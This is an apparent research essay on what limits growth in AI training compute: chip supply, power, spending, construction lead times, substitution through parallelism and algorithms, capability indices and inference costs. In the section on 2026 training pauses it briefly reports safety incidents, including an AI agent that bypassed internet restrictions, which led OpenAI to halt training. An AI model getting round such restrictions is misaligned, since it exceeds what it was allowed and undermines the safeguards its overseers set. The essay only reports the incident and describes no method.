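Competition for chips limits training clusters more than the worldwide total does. A copy of Epoch AI's method notes in *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the 16 million needed for a six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the chips are spread among many companies that use them for other work.

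The two dates are too close together to show which limit will bind first. The limit on chips, especially their memory, now looks at least as close as the limit on power. Memory shortages have already raised prices, while the record for power at a single site has kept rising. A developer can also get round a local power limit by connecting sites, but that doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. The shortages have not yet visibly slowed growth at the largest sites, where computing capacity grew faster than the long-run trend.

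Pilz and colleagues and the 2024 study order the limits differently, with power first. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It names chips and energy among the credible causes of a slowdown but finds no single compelling reason to expect growth to end before 2030.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work implies the earliest limit. In 2024 they expected training runs to reach the 10²⁸ FLOP threshold in about three years. Epoch AI's June projections gave Colossus 2 the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. A six-month run using the whole site at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers with sites this large can therefore soon test the prediction. If data movement became a problem, their chips would achieve a smaller share of peak speed.

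## When do money, construction time or a decision to stop end a trend first?

A developer can use the available power and chips only if someone pays for them and orders them years ahead. Neither money nor construction time has yet stopped the growth of AI computing, but if that growth continues at recent rates, both should slow it by around 2030. Decisions to stop are harder to forecast. In 2026, two companies interrupted some of their training for weeks.

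### The trend that doubled every 3.4 months

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law.

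OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and most from the next two years used 10 to 100. These increases were affordable because spending started very low.

OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the growth in training compute. But the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI judged that "absolute limits remain far away". If compute grew tenfold a year at constant prices, the cost of hardware for the largest run would rise 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion, in only 5.3 years.

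### Two attempts to price the curve

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He set the ceiling for private spending on one experiment at $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google. For a government, he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, a share comparable to that spent on the Manhattan Project.

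He calculated that private companies would reach their ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so he gave ten years as the outer limit. His times are slightly too long because he subtracted the fall in prices from the years per tenfold increase instead of from the growth per year. The correct figures are 3.5 to 4.2 years for companies and 4.5 to 5.5 years for the government.

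*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the price of renting Google's AI chips to estimate the cost of continuing the trend in training compute. The trend implied a training run of just over 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. The report then projected the cost forward and compared it with the largest projects governments had paid for.

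| Analysis | Ceiling on one training run | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | $20 billion (a large company) | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey | $200 billion (1% of US GDP) | 2023 to 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | $13 billion (search for the Higgs boson) | May 2023 |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 billion (Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP) | October 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | Every AI chip in every data centre for three years | December 2025 |
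| Lohn and Musser | All of US GDP | June 2026 |

The highest money ceiling is more than a thousand times the lowest, but the trend reaches them only about four years apart. Falling prices also make little difference. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the trend would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. AI chips have improved slightly faster than that, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which would delay the crossing by about two more months.

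Lohn and Musser probably greatly overestimated the number of AI chips. They assumed that 35 million reached data centres each year, partly because 37% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres and they applied that share to the number of chips. As their report acknowledged, data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips, so they make up a smaller share of units. But even a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year.

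### How the forecasts held up

Both analyses were right that the trend couldn't last, but it had broken long before the money ran out. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied nine doublings between the two systems. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 was below the trend line and suggested that a slowdown might have begun, yet they also described the trend as largely uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

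The gap between the trend and actual training runs kept widening. In 2022, the year of Carey's private ceiling, the trend required a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 that year. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. By June 2026 the trend line was about 10,000 times higher than that. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing them, but those models are very unlikely to be large enough to close the gap.

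Later estimates of growth are much lower. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and 5x a year since 2020 for leading language models. OpenAI's rate was higher partly because the period it chose ended with an unusually large training run.

Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms than on extra compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that compute growth had slowed in the early 2020s and that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing too. Growth did slow, but at 5x a year, training compute still rose about 10,000-fold after 2020. Cost estimates can show that the current growth rate is unaffordable, but slower growth may remain affordable for many more years.

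### Why larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow well before developers ran out of money, because larger projects have longer lead times between the decision to build something and its use. An investor who was certain of the returns might pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Because the returns are uncertain, investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait for that evidence.

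| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

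Epoch AI inferred from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. Extending that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

A delay of five years may seem too long, since $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The reason is that delays accumulate. Suppose OpenAI expands in steps of 2.2x, and each step takes a year plus the lead time added so far. Reaching $1 trillion takes ln(1,000/15) / ln 2.2, or 5.3 steps. Each step adds log₁₀ 2.2, or 0.34 years, to the lead time of all later steps, so the total delay is roughly

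0.34 · 5.3² / 2 ≈ 4.8 years.

The total delay depends heavily on how much time each tenfold increase is assumed to add. Epoch AI thought it plausible that a tenfold increase would add only four months, which would cut the total delay to about 1.6 years. The essay gives its central estimate as a year in one place and eight months in another. With eight months, the total delay would be about 3.2 years.

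The rule also depends heavily on the last row of the table. Between $3 billion and $30 billion, lead times rise by only about half a year to a year. The increase to four or five years comes from the new fab, which the developer doesn't build itself. Chip makers build fabs for many customers and can start before any one developer commits money, so a developer might not have to wait that long.

Epoch AI raised other objections to its own argument. Better tests of a model's economic value might let investors predict returns without waiting for each product. Companies can shorten lead times, for example by applying for permits before funding is in place. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take up to two years. A government could pay for a huge expansion at once, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, though perhaps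 a smaller one.

The argument applies to a company's total compute, not directly to its largest training run. A developer can assign a larger share of its chips to training, and Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4x longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, when extending them further would stop being worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

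### What companies have spent since

So far spending has grown faster than assumed in the lead-time argument. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Growth of 2.2x a year would bring that to $35 billion in 2026, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

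Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, by about 4x a year compared with 3x at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's compute had grown 3x a year from $15 billion in 2025, the same calculation would put its trillion-dollar cluster in 2029 without added lead times and in late 2032 with them. The faster growth rate alone moves the forecast about three years earlier.

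The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Actual spending in the first quarter was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), up from $140.6 billion the quarter before and within 1% of Epoch AI's February forecast. Epoch AI projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

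Construction times have also been at the shorter end of the estimates. Epoch AI now puts the build time of a gigawatt data centre at about two years. The 2025 essay had cited Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a four-to-five-year project, to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. In November 2026 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The essay's date was for a cluster of more than 1.5 GW, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, but the site appears to be well ahead of the earlier schedule.

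These figures are evidence against the idea that investors wait for each round of products before they pay for the next. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW in operation and was planning for more than 10 GW in 2027. The figures don't refute the lead-time argument, though, because it predicts the largest delays for projects that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In the short run, developers could pay for more chips than suppliers could deliver, so construction time was a closer limit than money. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. If buyers had lacked money, chips would have gone unused and rents would have fallen. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens from language models was growing about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing 3x to 4x.

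Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic in August and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. One reason to believe this is that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But investors distinguish between companies. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company spent so much on compute.

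### When leading developers can no longer take over others' chips

OpenAI and Anthropic could expand this fast partly because they took a growing share of the chips that already existed or were on their way to other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's second Colossus data centre and all of the first, which was already built and had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The lead-time table leaves out this option, which helps explain why growth hasn't slowed as predicted.

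The option has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, they would use all of it after

t = ln(100/20) / (ln 4 − ln 3) ≈ 5.6 years.

New computing capacity has recently grown only 2.5x a year. If the world total grew at that rate, the two companies would use all of it after 3.4 years, or around 2029. Their growth would have to slow sooner, because Google, Meta and other users would compete for the same chips.

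After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as total production. If chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the industry would have to raise spending 2.7x a year to keep compute growing 4x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach almost $20 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current annual world output, which is somewhat more than $100 trillion. Epoch AI considered such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Even if spending stopped growing, the industry would still add chips every year.

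### The case for slower growth after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, the forum post that also predicted a shortage of text, estimates how much growth would be left once spending stops rising. It starts from the cost and speed of leading training systems.

| Year | Training system | FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
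| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | | $770 billion |

The performance of training systems grew about 3.55x a year, while their cost grew 2.35x. According to the post, spending $140 billion is borderline plausible, but nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending then stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which the post estimates at 1.4x a year. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or about 22 years, until 2050.

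One objection in the replies was that the cost figures include Nvidia's large profit margins, which competition could reduce. The post's author answered that lower margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year. If prices fell soon, compute would grow faster before 2029, making the later slowdown look sharper.

Another commenter started from chip supply instead of spending. In this model, compute grows through better chips, higher chip production and a larger share of chips going to one training run. The share can't grow forever, and production will eventually need new fabs. The commenter expected growth of 1.3x a year from production and 1.2x from better chips, or about 1.56x combined. The author then revised the assumption of constant spending, because the largest investment projects had still grown three- to fourfold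 in the 25 years after the dot-com boom. If spending grew 1.1x a year, compute would grow about 1.55x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

A third commenter questioned both sides' assumption that chips would keep improving. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if spending on AI chips levelled off, research budgets might too, and progress would slow further. The author agreed that this would worsen the slowdown but saw no clear evidence that the effect was strong. Recent data are more favourable, because at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years even with constant spending.

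The post's date depends mostly on the spending ceiling. Asked what revenue would justify such investments, the author suggested about $100 billion a year for a company whose product is mildly useful to everyone, like today's technology giants. AI that could do a large part of human work would have a market of tens of trillions of dollars. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026, so $100 billion no longer looks like a distant limit. A $140 billion system would cost only about a fifth of what the hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

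Even so, if developers could afford $770 billion instead of $140 billion, growth at the old rate would last only two more years. In the discussion, the author also doubted that a 5 GW site for one company would be ready by 2028 and thought 2 GW more likely, which fits the sites now under construction. Construction time might therefore slow the trend slightly before money does.

### Training pauses in 2026

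All these forecasts assume that developers want to train as much as they can afford. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after safety incidents, and no model of supply or spending had included such pauses.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for the deployment of its latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

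OpenAI announced a broader pause by 25 September, after another incident five days earlier. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

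If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay leaves a developer's compute about 6% below trend, and a six-month delay would leave it at less than half the trend level.

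## When one quantity stalls, does overall progress stall?

When one quantity stalls, engineers can usually get part of the same benefit from another, though how much varies a great deal. A model trained with 6% less compute than the trend predicts, for example, isn't necessarily 6% worse, because compute is only one of the things that improve models. Forecasters often conclude that progress has ended when a trend does, which is the opposite of the mistake behind the 30-gigahertz forecasts. In AI, substitution has so far worked well enough for overall progress to speed up, though several of the gains can't be repeated.

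### The Red Brick Wall

The "Red Brick Wall" in the 1999 and 2001 chip roadmaps was named after the red table cells that marked requirements with no known solution. Many of these requirements belonged to the 100-nanometre process node. The 2001 edition moved the wall from 2005 to 2003, apparently because chip makers were shrinking transistors ahead of schedule and would reach 100 nanometres sooner.

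Much of the concern was about electrons tunneling through the thin insulator inside each transistor. The 2001 roadmap suggested that low-power chips might need a new insulator by around 2005. But manufacturers had passed the wall by 2003, when they were mass-producing 90-nanometre chips, four years before Intel sold its first chips with a new insulator. In the meantime, Intel stopped thinning the old insulator and instead stretched the silicon crystal, which lets charge move through it faster.

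A red cell marks a requirement that engineers did not yet know how to meet when the roadmap came out. It is weak evidence of a physical limit, and requirements many years ahead were always likely to be red. The roadmap's warnings about leakage were still useful, because a different kind of leakage helped stop clock speeds from rising in 2004. Someone who took the wall of red cells to mean the end of progress in chips would have been wrong about transistor counts but roughly right about clock speeds.

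### How far can extra cores replace a faster clock?

A faster clock speeds up every step of a program, while extra cores speed up only the steps that can run at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this matters. If a share p of the original running time can be divided evenly among n cores, and the rest can't be divided at all, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

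Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 minutes of that work can be split across cores. On 16 cores, the split work takes about 6 minutes and the rest still takes 5, so the job finishes in about 11 minutes, roughly 9 times as fast. However many cores are added, the job still takes at least 5 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 20x.

| Divisible share of the work | 6 cores | 16 cores | Unlimited cores |
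|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.0x | 4.0x | 5x |
| 95% | 4.8x | 9.1x | 20x |
| 99% | 5.7x | 13.9x | 100x |

The table gives a rough measure of how well additional cores made up for the forecast clock speed that processors did not reach. Intel's Core i7-980X of 2010 had six cores at 3.33 GHz, while Gelsinger had forecast 20 to 30 GHz. The six cores match a single core at about 16 GHz when 95% of a program can be split among them, but only 5.7 GHz when 50% can. Even when the whole program can be split, they match a single core at 20 GHz, the bottom of the forecast range. The real loss was smaller than this implies, since a 20 GHz processor would have spent much of its time waiting for memory.

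Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs, and that the divisible part usually grows the most. If a larger job spends 5% of its time on indivisible work when it runs on 16 cores, a single core would take 15.25 times as long (0.05 + 0.95 × 16). For this job, the 16 cores are almost as good as one core that is 16 times as fast.

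AI training fits Gustafson's description well. A larger model mostly means larger matrices, and a chip can calculate the entries of a matrix in parallel. This is why AI moved to graphics processors with thousands of slow cores, and why the stall in clock speeds held it back so little. Some steps in a training run must still happen in sequence, but this limits only runs far larger than today's.

### Where the speed of AI chips came from

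The speed of AI chips grew much faster than their transistor counts. Nvidia's published peak speeds for two data-centre GPUs, the P100 (2016) and the H100 (2022), can be used to roughly separate the causes. Both have general-purpose cores, but the H100 also has tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices.

| Arithmetic used | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
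| P100, 32-bit numbers | 10.6 | |
| H100, 32-bit numbers | 67 | 6.3x |
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 134 | 2.0x |
| H100, 16-bit numbers on tensor cores | 989 | 7.4x |
| H100, 8-bit numbers on tensor cores | 1,979 | 2.0x |

Peak speed rose about 187-fold from the P100 to the H100. The H100 has 5.2 times as many transistors and a clock that is about a third faster, which accounts for a factor of 6.3. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 4 and specialised circuits a factor of 7.4. Together, these gains doubled peak speed in less than ten months, whereas transistors and clock speed alone would have doubled it about every 27 months. A developer who already used 16-bit numbers in 2016 gained less, about 93-fold, because the P100 ran twice as fast on them as on longer numbers.

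Shorter numbers can't keep contributing at this rate. Going from 8 bits to 1 takes only three halvings, which could add at most about another 8x, and models would probably become too inaccurate before then. The gain from tensor cores is also hard to repeat. A general-purpose core has to fetch and interpret an instruction for every few operations, which can take more energy than the arithmetic. A tensor core performs many operations per instruction, so it uses less of that energy per operation. Once this overhead is a small share of the total, reducing it further helps very little, much as adding cores stops helping under Amdahl's law.

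Whole systems have sped up more than the peak speed of their chips has. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared how fast Nvidia's H100 systems and its GB300 systems, which link 72 GPUs, run language models. The GB300 was up to 65 times as fast when both used 8-bit numbers and up to 100 times as fast when it used 4-bit numbers, so the shorter format added only about 1.5x. Transistors per GPU had risen 2.6-fold, so most of the best-case gain must have come from elsewhere, probably from memory and faster links between chips. The largest ratios come from the conditions that suit the older system least.

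### More agent work from the same arithmetic

Running a trained model is called inference, and a growing part of it serves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. Their combined capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6×, while their peak speed on 8-bit numbers had grown only 2.6×.

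The difference comes from agents' heavy use of memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the analysis, describes the modelled workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip that handles many such requests at once has to store all that context and read it repeatedly, so the size and speed of its memory matter as much as its arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for this workload but only 50% of the world's peak computing speed. Per unit of peak speed, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much capacity for this workload as the other chips.

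These are modelled figures. In a test with the Chinese language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the 4.6x still holds. If they come closer to their predicted throughput because programmers have had more time to tune software for them, the true growth is lower. The stated range of 4.2x to 5.1x covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies bought, but not about how far each kind falls short of its predicted throughput.

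Growth in total agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if added capacity keeps growing at that rate, annual growth in the total will gradually fall towards 3.3x. Modelled capacity per GPU rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300, but should rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin generation.

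### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. It has not published the training compute of either model, but GPT-5 probably used less. GPT-5 was still much better, though someone judging models by training compute alone would have expected it to be slightly worse.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure the difference by combining scores from many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the results at once, so doing well on a test raises a model's score more if other models do poorly on it. The units are arbitrary; Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on it. When Epoch AI introduced the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

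GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, more than 12 points below GPT-5. Part of that gap predates GPT-5, since OpenAI's o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The table shows how fast the best scores have risen. The last two rows are each calculated from a single pair of models, so they are less reliable than the fitted trends.

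| Models compared | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Best models before April 2024 | about 8 |
| Best models after April 2024 | about 15 |
| Best non-reasoning models | 6 |
| Best reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 15 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | about 19 |

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, though estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. The latest record, 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is above the trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year would double time horizons about every 4.3 months.

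The index has weaknesses that could inflate recent models' scores. Developers can train for well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who publish their models train for them more aggressively. Scores also shift as new results come in, and Claude Fable 5 has been listed at both 161 and 162.5. Errors of this size could explain much of the difference between 14 and 15 points a year, but not a gap of 12 points.

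GPT-5 shows that a developer can improve its models while one use of compute shrinks. This isn't evidence that compute no longer matters, because OpenAI's total computing capacity kept growing, and the company used it for experiments, for running its models and for other kinds of training. A shortage of chips, by contrast, would affect all the uses at once.

### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and better algorithms

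Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems, accounts for part of the gain. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, which makes comparing the two unusually clean. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. At 14 points a year, that difference equals nearly half a year of progress without a new base model.

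R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra computation at the time of use. The two are closely connected, because a model that works step by step can check its results and abandon a bad approach, but it has to learn to use the extra length well.

A chart that OpenAI published with o1 gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning and longer answers each contribute. It plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against the logarithm of compute. In the philosopher Toby Ord's reading, described in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly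 half as steep, so reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from longer answers.

Ord found broadly similar results for later OpenAI models. But the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. Also, in another study that Epoch AI cites, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though that study used far less compute than OpenAI did. The 10,000x figure is therefore best read as an estimate for OpenAI's 2024 methods.

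Longer answers also eventually stop helping. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test of five effort settings on programming tasks. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest setting to 89.8% at the third, then slipped to about 88% at the two highest, which cost much more. The testers found that the model wrote more complicated programs and made more mistakes at those two settings.

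Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation) or train a model to reason more concisely. They can also avoid repeating calculations when running a model for users. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a little over fivefold a year.

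Estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls differ enormously. In February 2026 Epoch AI put the rate at very roughly 5x to 10x a year, but its summary of research findings gives 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level chosen. Over two years, a $1,000 cost would fall to about $12 at 9x a year, or to about a tenth of a cent at 900x. The lower estimates are probably more useful, because the wider range comes from work that left out reasoning models and may reflect training on the tests.

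Algorithms account for only part of the fall. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and dividing a yearly fall of 5x to 10x by 1.49 leaves 3.4x to 6.7x. Some of the remainder may come from thinner profit margins, since most of these estimates use prices rather than costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on leading tests came from models that cost more to run, which a chart of scores alone doesn't show.

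### Will these gains last?

One of Ord's essays, listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, attributes most of the recent gains to extra computation per answer. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning improves models little for the compute it uses, and helps mainly by letting them use longer answers. As reinforcement learning approaches its limits, developers would have to rely on more computation per answer, and growth in compute would drive progress much less than it has so far. A company pays for training once, however many customers it has, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* adds that forecasts based on METR's time horizons leave out the cost of the work, which may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks.

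Epoch AI agrees with much of this, including the claim that extra computation per answer often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does. Its main objection is that the high cost doesn't last. If a job costs $50,000 on the first AI system able to do it, and costs fall 10x a year, it will cost $500 two years later, or $2,000 if costs fall only 5x a year.

Two Anthropic models released in 2026 provide evidence for both arguments. Running a standard set of tests on Claude Fable 5 in June cost $9,940, twice as much as for its predecessor, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). Six weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and cost 26% less per task.

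Whether Ord's rising costs matter also depends on what they are compared with. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of each AI attempt with what a person would charge for the same task. If one model does a $100 job for $5 and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50, the cost has risen tenfold, but the AI is still 20 times cheaper than a person. Redwood Research found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not increased across successive leading models. When it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore reserves the term inference scaling for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost.

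The three positions fit into one formula. Let a be the yearly factor by which the cost of newly possible tasks rises relative to their value, and b the yearly factor by which the cost of any given task then falls. If the leading models keep improving at a steady pace, each year's new abilities take ln a / ln b years longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable ability therefore advances at

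1 / (1 + ln a / ln b)

of the speed of the leading models.

| Yearly rise in relative cost (a) | Costs then fall 10x a year | 5x a year | 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2x | 77% | 70% | 50% |
| 5x | 59% | 50% | 30% |

Redwood Research's results put *a* close to 1, the value at which there is no slowdown. Even if Ord is right that relative costs are rising, affordable progress in these examples would continue at half speed or better under Epoch AI's rates of decline. The worst case requires both rising costs and a slower decline. Epoch AI considers a slower decline possible, because models below some size may never become capable agents, and distilled models tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

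The formula assumes that the leading models improve steadily, which is the part of Ord's forecast that Epoch AI's reply addresses least. Reinforcement learning could expand quickly while it was a small part of the training budget. If its share rises from 2% to 50%, that 25-fold increase can't be repeated, and afterwards it can grow only as fast as the budget. Developers may find better training methods, as Epoch AI expects, or a more productive use of compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers one such use, which is to spend inference compute inside the company to train the next model. All later users then share that cost, so the objection about paying for each use no longer applies.

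## How can a projection be tested before it is believed?

A forecaster can test a projection by working out what the growth would consume and whether anyone could supply it in time and would want to. This rarely requires inside knowledge. Gelsinger's 2001 paper contained both a forecast of 20 to 30 GHz and the power calculation that undermined it, but he never used the calculation to check the forecast. A fixed procedure makes such a check harder to skip.

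### Eight steps

1. Define the quantity, and find out whether the published figure is a target or a forecast.
2. Write the quantity as a product of its inputs.
3. Estimate the supply of each input and how fast that supply grows.
4. Calculate a crossing date for each input, with a range.
5. Ask who would have to pay, and whether they would gain.
6. Add lead times.
7. List the substitutes.
8. Write down in advance an observation that would show that the trend had broken.

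Testing a projection starts with defining the quantity, because closely related measures can have different record holders. In November 2026 New Carlisle had the most power of any AI data centre, but Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 largest by computing capacity. A forecaster who switches between the two measures can find growth that appears in neither.

Announced capacity is usually a target. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that only half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be used. This share looks slightly too low given those assumptions, since a site that falls short of its plan still uses some power. Even so, adding up announcements could overestimate the power used by a factor of three or four.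 The overestimate should be smaller for sites already under construction.

Writing the quantity as a product of factors shows what the trend depends on. Pilz and colleagues split the 2.5x annual growth in cluster performance into 1.6x growth in the number of chips and 1.6x growth in performance per chip. More chips require factories, electricity and money, while faster chips require better designs, so either factor could stall without the other. If chips stopped improving, developers would need 2.5 times as many every year to stay on trend, and power demand would grow just as fast.

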